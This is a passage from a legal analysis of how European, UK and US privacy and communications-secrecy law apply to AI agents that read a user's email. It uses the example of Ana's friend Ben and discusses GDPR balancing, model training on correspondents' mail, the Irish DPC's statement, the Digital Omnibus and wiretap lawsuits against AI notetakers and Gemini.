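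A note can also become wrong. If Ben recovers, an undated note will still describe him as ill. The EDPB says accuracy is difficult to ensure when a company keeps data for a long time, and it recommends recording the collection date. A provider could date each note, show Ana which email it came from and delete it when she deletes the email. With these safeguards, a short note she requested would probably pass the balancing test, unless it contained special category data. Automatic notes about correspondents probably would not, at least where they concern anything the correspondent would mind a stranger knowing.

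### Training on Ben's messages

A company may have a legitimate interest in improving its models, and training on real mail might teach an agent to be more careful with other people's secrets. But the EDPB tells developers to consider synthetic data first and to collect only what they need. Researchers have used invented mailboxes to measure how often agents leak information, so invented mail may be enough for much of the training too.

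The balancing test is harder for the provider to pass. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public, limits what the model can memorise and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The Board thinks this developer would generally pass. But Ben's email is private, and the Board suggests leaving out even social network posts that can be seen only after logging in, although any member of the network could open them.

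A company also cannot easily delete one person's data from a trained model. CERRE mentions a Cologne court that reportedly applied the balancing test in a developer's favour, but that case concerned public posts on Meta's platforms.

### The Irish regulator's statement

On 4 December 2026, after some weeks of talks with several global technology companies, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published a statement on AI agents and "other personalised intelligence tools". The DPC said that an agent connected to email or direct messages gains access "on an unprecedented scale" to what may be some of the most private data about a person. It added that the people who write to that person probably do not know about the agent or that it might process their data.

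Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private message services through people's use of an agent or similar tool. The DPC obtained "clear commitments" that they will not do this. It told the companies that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and called it "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". It will check that they keep these commitments and may take further regulatory action.

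The DPC warned that connecting an agent to services containing special category data, such as health information, creates significant risks. It told the companies not to train on this data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have promised not to train on it, and talks on this and other issues continue.

The word "non-users" matters most for Ben, because it means the DPC regards the companies as answerable to people like him for training. The commitments also seem to cover indirect training, where an agent repeats an email in its answer and the provider trains on the answer. A company would have a poor argument that its model's summary is not a private communication, since the sentence "Ben started treatment in March" discloses the same fact whether Ben or the agent wrote it. But the DPC has not published the commitments, so outsiders cannot check how they apply to such answers.

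The statement is also not a formal decision. The DPC did not explain which articles of the GDPR the plans would have breached, and a court could disagree. The DPC's supervision work, described in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), is voluntary for companies, separate from formal inquiries and meant to change products before they reach the European market. Supervision can stop a plan within weeks, whereas the WhatsApp inquiry took almost three years. But supervision gives Ben no published findings to rely on in a claim of his own.

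Neither the DPC nor Telecompaper named the companies, and none of them appears to have reacted publicly by the following day.

The statement covers only training. The DPC did not mention the household exemption, so it is unclear whether it considers users like Ana exempt. It also did not decide whether a provider may read Ben's emails to answer her questions, keep them in her chats or turn them into memories. It will continue to assess other issues with agents together with its European counterparts. In September, it was already expecting more cases about agents, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

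It advised the public to learn how to opt out of training, but this is of little use to Ben because the opt-out settings are usually in the user's account. The statement also does not cover the UK, where the ICO would have to obtain its own commitments.

### Illness in ordinary mail

For the message about Ben's depression, the provider also needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data, and few of the exceptions apply to a mailbox. Ben has not given the provider his explicit consent, and he did not make his illness public by telling Ana. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban applies to the whole set.

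Read strictly, the prohibition on processing sensitive data would make it unlawful for a provider's agent to open any thread in which somebody mentions an illness. It would also make ordinary webmail unlawful, since email companies store huge numbers of such messages, but regulators do not treat webmail as unlawful. One solution is to treat a company that only stores or searches mail on an exempt person's instructions as that person's processor. Another is to interpret the prohibition more flexibly for companies that come across sensitive data by accident.

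The EDPB takes the flexible approach in its draft on web scraping. It relies on *GC and Others* (2019), in which people had asked Google to remove search results about them. The CJEU refused to exempt search engines from Article 9, but held that the prohibition binds them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB would extend this reasoning to a scraper if four conditions are met:

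- its activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to avoid them, and never on purpose;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether sensitive data are present;
- it does what it can to stop the data from spreading.

For the last condition, the EDPB expects a company to filter data before collecting them, and to delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them or receives a plausible request. The company must also test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, and block answers that reveal them.

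Law firms have stressed different parts of this. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* emphasises that unintended processing without an Article 9 exception is not necessarily unlawful. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* starts from the Article 9 prohibition, which also covers accidental collection, and warns that developers still run a legal risk. Slaughter and May's reading is closer to the EDPB's conclusion, though the Board insists that *GC and Others* is not a general exemption.

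The EDPB's reasoning only partly fits Ana's mailbox. An agent looking for a free evening works rather like a search engine, and it has to open a message to see what is in it. If a message mentions Ben's depression, the agent processes health data incidentally. The provider could leave the illness out of the answer and delete the retrieved text immediately. But if Ana asks how Ben is doing, the agent is looking for health data and the EDPB's reasoning no longer covers it, even though she only wants to know what he has already told her.

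The output filters have the same mismatch. The EDPB wants to prevent a model from revealing people's illnesses to strangers, but Ben chose to tell Ana about his. A filter that hid his message about stopping his medication could harm him more than the agent's summary would. A better rule for mail would let the agent show Ana anything her friends sent her, but keep sensitive passages out of memory, human review and training.

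The EDPB's approach offers little help with memory, because the feature selects a fact and stores it for later use, which is hard to describe as accidental. A note that Ben is allergic to nuts is also health data, and Article 9 has no exception for a friend's good intentions, even though the note could protect him at dinner. Asking for explicit consent is realistic here, because Ana can ask Ben whether her agent may remember his allergy, then pass his answer on to the provider.

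The EDPB wrote its draft for data scraped from the public web, so a provider cannot rely on it for private mail. The Board invited comments until 30 October 2026, and the final text may differ.

### Telling Ben

Article 14 applies when a company obtains personal data from somebody other than the person concerned. The company must tell that person who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses the data, what kinds of data it has, where it got them, who receives them, how long it keeps them and what rights the person has. It must do this within a month, and no later than its first message to the person if it uses the data to communicate with them.

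A company need not tell people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says companies should not rely on this exception routinely outside archiving, research and statistics. They have to weigh the effort against how not knowing would affect people, considering how many people there are, how old the data are and what safeguards exist. Even a company that qualifies for the exception must publish the information and protect people in other ways.

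Two of the Board's examples show how it would apply this. In one, a developer collects 20 years of forum and social media posts from thousands or millions of people. The posts contain no direct identifiers and the developer has no means of contacting the people who wrote them, so a public notice is enough. In the other, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their full names and email addresses, so it must inform each of them.

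Ben looks more like a member of the closed group, because the provider has his name and address, the messages may be recent, and Ana has only 1,200 correspondents. A provider could answer that if a million customers connected mailboxes like Ana's, it would owe up to 1.2 billion notices. Many of those notices would go to the same people, though.

Other objections to notifying everyone are stronger than the number of people involved. To write to them all, the provider would have to extract addresses from parts of the mailbox that the agent has never opened, which would make the processing more intrusive. A notice that named Ana as the source would reveal to her therapist, her former partner and her tenant that she uses the product. A notice that left out her name would tell Ben only that somebody he once wrote to uses an AI agent, which he may have guessed.

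For most correspondents, a provider has a good case for the exception if the agent uses live search and stores little. The case is much weaker for people the agent keeps lasting notes about, because there are fewer of them and not knowing could harm them more.

The exception should not cover people the agent writes to. If the agent replies to Ben on Ana's behalf, the provider can, at almost no cost, add a line saying that an AI agent helped write the message and linking to a page for recipients. The line would have to be free of advertising, and Ana should know about it before she connects her account. On calls, the agent could say the same thing at the start.

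The page behind that link should be written for people without accounts. It could explain that the company receives messages from mailboxes its customers connect, how long it keeps them, whether staff may read them and how to object. Most people would never see the page, but journalists, regulators and groups such as Privacy International would, and they could compare it with what the company does.

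Publishing such a page does not by itself make the processing lawful. The EDPB points out that people do not reasonably expect something merely because a company has announced it. When the Board assesses what people expect, it also considers whether a website's owner has used a robots.txt file to tell scrapers to stay away. An equivalent marker in an email would let Ben ask agents not to remember or train on what he writes.

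### When Ben asks the company

Ben can make a request without an account. Article 15 entitles him to a copy of the data a controller holds about him, Article 16 lets him have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets him ask for deletion in certain cases. Under Article 21 he can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons related to his situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that outweigh his.

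The provider first has to find Ben's data. It could confirm that he controls his email address by sending him a message there, and then search for that address. But his words may be in chats that mention only "Ben", and searching every customer's conversations for that name would intrude on all those customers' privacy. Under Article 11, a controller that cannot identify someone in its records need not collect more data to do so, and most of that person's rights do not apply unless he supplies the missing details. Ben could supply Ana's name if he knew or suspected that she used the service.

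Ben's right of access conflicts with Ana's privacy. Under Article 15(4), his right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, and even confirming that Ana is a customer would disclose something about her. The company could send Ben only the sentences about him, without identifying the account they came from, but if he told only Ana about his treatment, those sentences would reveal her as the source. In difficult cases, the company could describe the kinds of data it holds and offer to delete the data, since deletion is probably what he wants anyway.

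Deletion would cover the provider's copies, such as retrieved text in chats, saved notes and review files. It would not cover the email in Ana's mailbox. She keeps that email as a private person, so she is exempt from the GDPR and Ben has no right under it to take the email back. Ana might object if the company removed a passage from her chat, but she would lose little because she could still read the original.

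Ben's objection is strongest against memory, training and human review, where his reasons are serious and the company's needs are modest. It is weaker against letting Ana's agent search for his emails, since honoring it would take a tool away from her to prevent something that barely affects him. The EDPB suggests that scrapers keep an opt-out list that people can join before any collection begins. A provider could keep a similar list of email addresses and use messages from those addresses only for immediate answers. The list would not cover what Ana's other friends write about Ben, so he would still need a way to complain about particular notes.

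None of this works well after training. CERRE argues that the right to erasure assumes a company can find and remove the data, which does not match how models store what they learn. It concludes that developers have to build compliance into the design. For private mail, the easiest way to do that is to leave it out of the training data.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to CERRE, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor thought this essentially unnecessary because regulators already accept it in principle. The word "operate" makes the article relevant to ordinary use of an agent as well as to training, but EU law does not define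 the word, so its limits are unclear.

The Commission's text refers to the interests of the controller but not those of third parties. CERRE sees no apparent justification for this and says it would make the AI rule weaker than the ordinary one. The omitted third parties are people like Ana, whose interests can justify processing. Ben's interests would still be weighed against the processing.

The omission might help Ben slightly, because under Article 88c alone the provider could not cite Ana's wish to see her friend and would have to rely on its own business interest. But the provider would probably use Article 6(1)(f) instead, unless a court decided that Article 88c had replaced it for AI.

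The Commission also proposed an unconditional right to object, which the GDPR now grants only for direct marketing. CERRE doubts this is justified for AI and predicts that few people would use it. The right would be the most useful part of the article for correspondents, since Ben, for example, could stop the processing without explaining his illness to the company.

National governments changed their minds about the article more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a Council draft of 15 April 2026 rejected it. A draft of 21 May restored it, according to *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026). The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl,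 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's main objection was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The Council's version, now Article 88bis, would let companies rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to process personal data for developing and operating AI. Cornelißen explains that the balancing test stays because it is part of that provision. Companies would have to take protective measures, and the right to object in Article 21 would apply whatever the legal basis. That right is conditional, so Ben would lose the stronger right to object that the Commission had proposed.

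The privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI*, reads the text very differently. It says processing "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, even when the data belongs to people who have never been customers of an AI company. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". The group is right that the article would cover people like Ben, and that restating existing duties adds little protection. Its claim that companies would always win is harder to accept if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen and CERRE expect. The practical danger is that companies would treat the article as a sign that legislators had already decided the balance in their favour. The DPC could still hold that training on private mail fails the test, but that decision would be harder to defend.

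The Council would add a narrow exception to Article 9 for special category data. Cornelißen says it would cover only data that is in training material incidentally, without the company having set out to collect it. The company would have to delete any such data it found or, if this was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception resembles the EDPB's approach to scraping and would be little help to an agent whose user asks about a friend's health. Earlier in the negotiations, Latvia objected in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

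Some less prominent changes would also affect correspondents. A new Article 25a would treat data with the names replaced as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. This would not apply to processors, so the GDPR would still cover contract reviewers who work on a company's behalf. Cornelißen also reports that companies could more easily refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. They would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. CERRE thinks critics have partly overstated the danger to the right of access, but it wants legislators to protect people's ability to use that right to challenge what AI systems do with their data.

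The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission only after that. In early October its political camps were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

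## Secrecy and privacy laws that bind exempt users

The household exemption frees Ana only from the GDPR. Laws on the secrecy of communications still apply to what her agent does, and Ben can still sue her, or in some cases her provider, under ordinary civil law. How much this helps him depends a good deal on the country.

### Whose consent counts when software reads a message

The EU's main law on the secrecy of messages is the ePrivacy Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002). It applies to people and companies through the national laws that implement it. *Article 5 Confidentiality of the communications* requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" by anyone other than the users, unless "the users concerned" consent or a law authorises it. The article has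 no household exemption.

Ben wrote the message and Ana received it, so both are users. Ana doesn't break the rule by reading his email, or by running software on her own computer that reads it for her, since nobody else sees it. It is less clear whether she breaks the rule when the agent sends the text to a company's server, because the company is not a user of that conversation.

The provider can argue that it intercepts nothing, because Ana has asked it to read a message that already reached her, as she might ask a secretary to read out her post. Recital 27 of the directive, which is about deleting traffic data, gives this some support because it treats the transmission of an email as complete once the addressee collects it from the server. On that view, the prohibition doesn't cover Ben's old emails but still covers a message that came in overnight. A task that passes each new email to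 the provider before Ana has seen it is therefore riskier than a search of old emails for the date of a dinner.

That distinction fits webmail poorly, because the messages stay on the mail company's server after Ana has read them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced the same problem in 2009, in a case where investigators had copied a man's emails from his provider's server. It held that the constitutional secrecy of telecommunications protected the emails, even if he had already read them, because he did not have sole control over them while they were on the server. The case was about the state's powers, not Article 5(1), but the court's reasoning about control applies to any mailbox that a company hosts.

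For years it was also doubtful whether the directive bound webmail companies. The CJEU held in 2019 that Gmail was not an "electronic communications service" under the telecoms rules of the time, but new definitions that have applied since December 2020 cover webmail and messaging apps. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption from Article 5(1) so that these companies could keep scanning messages for child abuse images. They probably would not have needed it unless automated scanning counted as interception. Neither the sender nor the recipient had asked for those scans, though.

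The plural in "the users concerned" suggests that Ben has to consent as well as Ana. Alternatively, only Ana may be concerned when a tool works on her copy at her request. The CJEU does not seem to have decided between these readings for someone's own mail. If Ben's consent is necessary, the provider cannot instead show that its interests outweigh his, because the directive has no equivalent of legitimate interests.

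The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is worded more strictly. It makes it a crime to intercept a message without lawful authority, including a message stored in the system after delivery. Outside officially authorised surveillance, consent makes an interception lawful only if both sender and recipient give it. But interception means monitoring or interfering with the system that carries the message, which is an odd description of a company opening a mailbox with its owner's permission.

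### Alice, Bob and the withdrawn regulation

In January 2017 the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive. Its Article 5 would have banned any "scanning" or "processing" of communications by outsiders, with a short list of exceptions. A provider could have analysed message content to give someone a particular service only with the consent of "the end-user or end-users concerned".

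Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues (2017) give an example of this in *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, a study for the European Parliament. Alice searches her webmail for messages from Bob, or for messages that mention "birthday". Her provider has to analyse Bob's emails to find them, so the proposal might have required Alice or the provider to ask Bob first. They thought asking him would be pointless, as would asking callers before a service translates Alice's incoming French phone calls into English. They suggested a household exception modelled on the one in the GDPR.

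EU regulators also wanted an exception to all-party consent. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, said in its *Opinion on the Proposal for a Regulation on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2017) that all parties should normally have to consent, but that one person's consent is enough when she wants to search and organise her own incoming mail. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 01/2017 on the Proposed Regulation for the ePrivacy Regulation* (2017) went further by including virtual assistants in the exception.

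The Working Party would have let the user's consent cover only the service she had asked for, and would have required everyone's consent for analytics, profiling or anything else that benefits the provider commercially. It added that someone who emails a user does not consent just because she has accepted her provider's terms. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues wanted the exception to cover only processing that the user specifically requests and that does not disproportionately affect other people's rights.

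Under such an exception, Ana's agent could have searched Ben's emails for a free evening, and could probably have ranked her mail overnight if she had turned that on. It is doubtful whether the exception would have covered a memory that collects facts about her friends without being told to, and training would have needed Ben's agreement.

The study also considered people who are only mentioned in messages. If Alice writes to Bob about Carol, a provider that both Alice and Bob have allowed to analyse their mail learns a great deal about Carol. Ben's therapist is in the same position as Carol. The EDPS wanted a provision stating that consent by the people communicating must not harm the rights of those they write about.

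None of this became law. The Parliament settled its position in October 2017 and the Council only in February 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *ePrivacy update*. In March 2021 the EDPB insisted in its *Statement 03/2021 on the ePrivacy Regulation* (2021) that the new law must not lower the protection in the directive. The Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text. The Commission approved the proposal's withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). It had concluded that agreement was unlikely and that technology and other legislation had made the proposal outdated, according to heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*. The 2002 directive therefore remains in force, and the Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would change its cookie rule but not Article 5(1).

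The debate is mixed evidence about the present law. The draft explicitly covered scanning and processing, which the directive does not, so a search that needed an exception under the draft may need none today. But the regulators asked for a new exception rather than relying on an existing one, and they didn't get it. If Article 5(1) does require Ben's consent, the directive has no exception for a provider that only wants to help Ana find an email.

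In practice, a regulator is unlikely to pursue a provider for a search tool that regulators wanted to permit. The provider cannot rely on this when it uses the messages for its own purposes. Regulators were united in objecting to such use in 2017, and their objection did not depend on the draft's wording.

### What Ben could claim in England

English courts protect confidences between friends. In *Stephens v Avery* (1988), a woman told a friend in confidence about a sexual relationship, and the friend passed the story to a newspaper. The woman sued, and the judge refused to strike out her claim. Someone suing for breach of confidence usually has to show that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty to protect it, and that the defendant used it without permission and to the claimant's detriment.

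Ben's account of his depression is plainly confidential, and Ana knows he told her as a friend. But he would have little chance of winning a claim over a dinner search, because Ana used his message to arrange to see him and a company's brief handling of the text does him no obvious harm. His claim would be stronger if he had asked her to keep the news to herself and she had then left on a setting that let the provider's staff read her chats.

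The email to the wrong Marta is more serious, because a colleague now knows about his illness. The agent's mistake may not give Ana a defence. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), the Court of Appeal held a company liable for using an inventor's idea for a carpet grip, which it had heard in confidence, even though it did not realise where the idea came from. A person who knows that information is confidential can be responsible for using it carelessly. The colleague also has a duty not to pass the email on once she sees what it is. Lord Goff gave a comparable example in the *Spycatcher* litigation of 1988, that of a passer-by who picks up an obviously private diary in the street.

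Misuse of private information is a newer claim that doesn't require any relationship between the parties. The House of Lords shaped it in *Campbell v MGN* (2004), where the model Naomi Campbell sued a newspaper for publishing details of her treatment for drug addiction. Courts ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether the other side's freedom of expression outweighs it. If Ana's agent published details of Ben's treatment on her public page, he would have a strong claim. She is free to explain why she is running for a mental health charity, but she doesn't need to name him to do so.

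Breach of confidence and misuse of private information normally require the defendant to do something with the information. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), where hackers had stolen a retailer's customer data, the High Court held that failing to keep data secure did not amount to either. Ben would therefore struggle to bring either claim against Ana if a stranger tricked her agent into handing over his messages. The provider would have the same defence to both claims, though it would still have security duties under the GDPR.

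Suing the provider over its ordinary operations would also be hard, whether as a group or alone. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), a man sued on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose hospital records a London NHS trust had passed to the AI company DeepMind. The Court of Appeal stopped the case because the patients' circumstances varied and not all of them had a realistic claim. Correspondents' circumstances vary even more. Ben could sue alone, but his damages might not cover his costs.

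An agent's mistake would seldom amount to harassment, one of the claims in the yacht club dispute. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions, which the defendant knows or ought to know amounts to harassment. Ana could meet that test if her agent emailed Ben every evening because he had not answered, and she left it running after he asked her to stop.

English law has no general right to control one's own image, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Fenty v Arcadia* (2015), a dispute over a T-shirt showing Rihanna's face. If the agent added a photograph of Ben to the public post, Ben would have to rely on misuse of private information, or on copyright if he took the picture himself.

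### Personality rights in Germany

German law starts from a broader right, the general right of personality, which private people can enforce against one another. The Federal Court of Justice recognised it in 1954, after a lawyer wrote to a newspaper on behalf of Hjalmar Schacht, formerly Hitler's economics minister, and the paper printed an altered version among its readers' letters. The court held that the writer of a letter generally decides whether, and in what form, it becomes public. Ben would have the same right over an email that Ana's agent posted.

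A later ruling could matter even if the agent discloses nothing. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice ordered a photographer to delete intimate pictures of his former partner, although she had agreed to them and he had not published them, because keeping them gave him a power over her that she no longer accepted. Ben might make the same argument about a file in which the agent has collected everything he ever wrote about his illness. The argument would be bold, because the order did not extend to everyday photographs and Ben chose to send the emails. But it is his closest substitute for the right to erasure, which he cannot use against Ana because she is exempt.

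Germany does have an image right. A 1907 statute normally requires a person's consent to publish their picture, so the photograph in the charity post would be unlawful even if it showed nothing private. The criminal code also makes recording another person's private speech without authority punishable by up to three years in prison. An agent that secretly recorded Ana's calls with Ben could expose her to prosecution, even if her reasons were purely domestic.

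Under the right of personality, a judge must weigh both sides' interests, and Ana has a strong interest in managing her own letters. This is another reason not to extend the Bad Hersfeld ruling on WhatsApp contacts to everyone who connects a mailbox.

### Why American law needs no household exemption

If Ana lived in California, the main privacy statutes would not apply to her in the first place. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit businesses that are large or trade heavily in personal data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it protects the notes Ben's therapist keeps but not what Ben tells a friend.

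A large AI provider is a business under the California act, so if Ben lived there, he could ask what it holds about him. He would have a weaker claim to deletion, because that right covers only information the business collected from the person who asks, and the provider collected his emails from Ana.

Correspondents therefore sue under wiretap laws. The federal Wiretap Act allows an interception if one party to the conversation consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires all parties to consent and lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving loss. It also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper, so in theory a user could be liable along with her provider.

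Timing is the main obstacle to such a claim against an agent that uses live search. Federal courts in California treat a message as intercepted only if someone acquires it during transmission. A separate federal law protects stored mail but lets the addressee authorise access. Ben would have a better argument against a task that processes his email on arrival.

### People without Gmail accounts

Google used to scan Gmail messages to choose advertisements. The people who sued included some who had no Gmail account and had only emailed someone who did. In September 2013 Judge Lucy Koh allowed most of the case to proceed, as Robertson reported in *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning*. Google had compared itself to an assistant who opens a business colleague's letters, and argued that people who email a Gmail user accept such processing. Koh refused to infer consent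 just because someone had sent an email. But she dismissed a claim under California's separate rule on recording confidential conversations, because people who send an email know that the recipient can easily pass it on.

In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, because some people had known about the scanning and others had not, so consent had to be judged person by person. The named plaintiffs then settled. A new suit, *Matera v. Google*, was filed in 2015 on behalf of people without Gmail accounts. In June 2017 Google announced that it would stop using the content of consumer Gmail to personalise advertisements, and in early 2018 Koh approved a settlement that restricted such scanning of incoming mail for three years. Class members received no money, and no court issued a final ruling on whether the scanning was illegal.

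### Notetakers and Gemini

Since 2025, the same arguments have returned in cases about AI features. The case closest to Ben's position concerns Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the plaintiffs attended such meetings but had no Otter accounts. They say that only the account holder agreed to the recording, that Otter trained its AI on the conversations, and that it left its customers to obtain everyone else's consent. The account holder's consent would normally defeat the federal claim, so the plaintiffs rely on the exception for interceptions that further a crime or civil wrong, as MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains.

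In August 2026 a federal judge in California let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed, including those about real-time interception, eavesdropping by a third party and voice data. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the claim of unauthorised computer access and some plaintiffs' privacy claims. Otter had described itself as a service working for the meeting's host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* reports that the judge would not accept this at such an early stage, because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including machine learning. The judge was deciding only whether the claims were pleaded well enough to continue.

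The Working Party drew almost the same line in 2017 between a service the user requests and a use that benefits the provider. American judges disagree about how to apply it. In a 2025 case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone, Judge Susan Illston held that a vendor can be a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for itself, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Other judges treat the vendor as an extension of its customer unless it actually uses the conversation for itself. Illston's test is stricter for mail agents, because a provider could fail it even if it had never trained on anyone's mail.

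A dental company did better in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), a federal case about software that analysed its patients' calls. According to Inside Class Actions, the court held that the analysis fell within the ordinary course of the phone service, that refining the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to it, and that the company was not liable merely for using the tool. Holland & Knight (2026) concludes that the early rulings are split and set no clear rule.

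Two more meeting participants have recently sued notetaking companies. In December 2025 a woman named Cruz sued Fireflies.AI in Illinois over the collection of her voice data in a meeting the month before, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. In late July 2026 another woman sued Granola in California, alleging that it secretly intercepted her Teams or Zoom calls, as Mondaq reports. Barnes & Thornburg considers her federal claim weak in *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* because the user had consented, which would leave her relying on California statutes although she lives in Florida.

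The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google*, filed in 2025, say that Google turned Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because they had not alleged that Gemini had affected their own data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The judge allowed them to try again, and in the latest reported step they filed an amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

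The original complaint was brought for people in the United States who have Google accounts, according to the National Law Review, so it did not cover someone who writes to a Gmail user from another service. Wen, a lawyer who analysed the ruling, explains that Judge Wise refused to consider an order against Google partly because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. Ben cannot turn off a setting in Ana's account, so someone in his position might answer that objection better than the plaintiffs did. But he would also have to show that Gemini had read his messages, and the evidence for that would be in Ana's account and on Google's servers.
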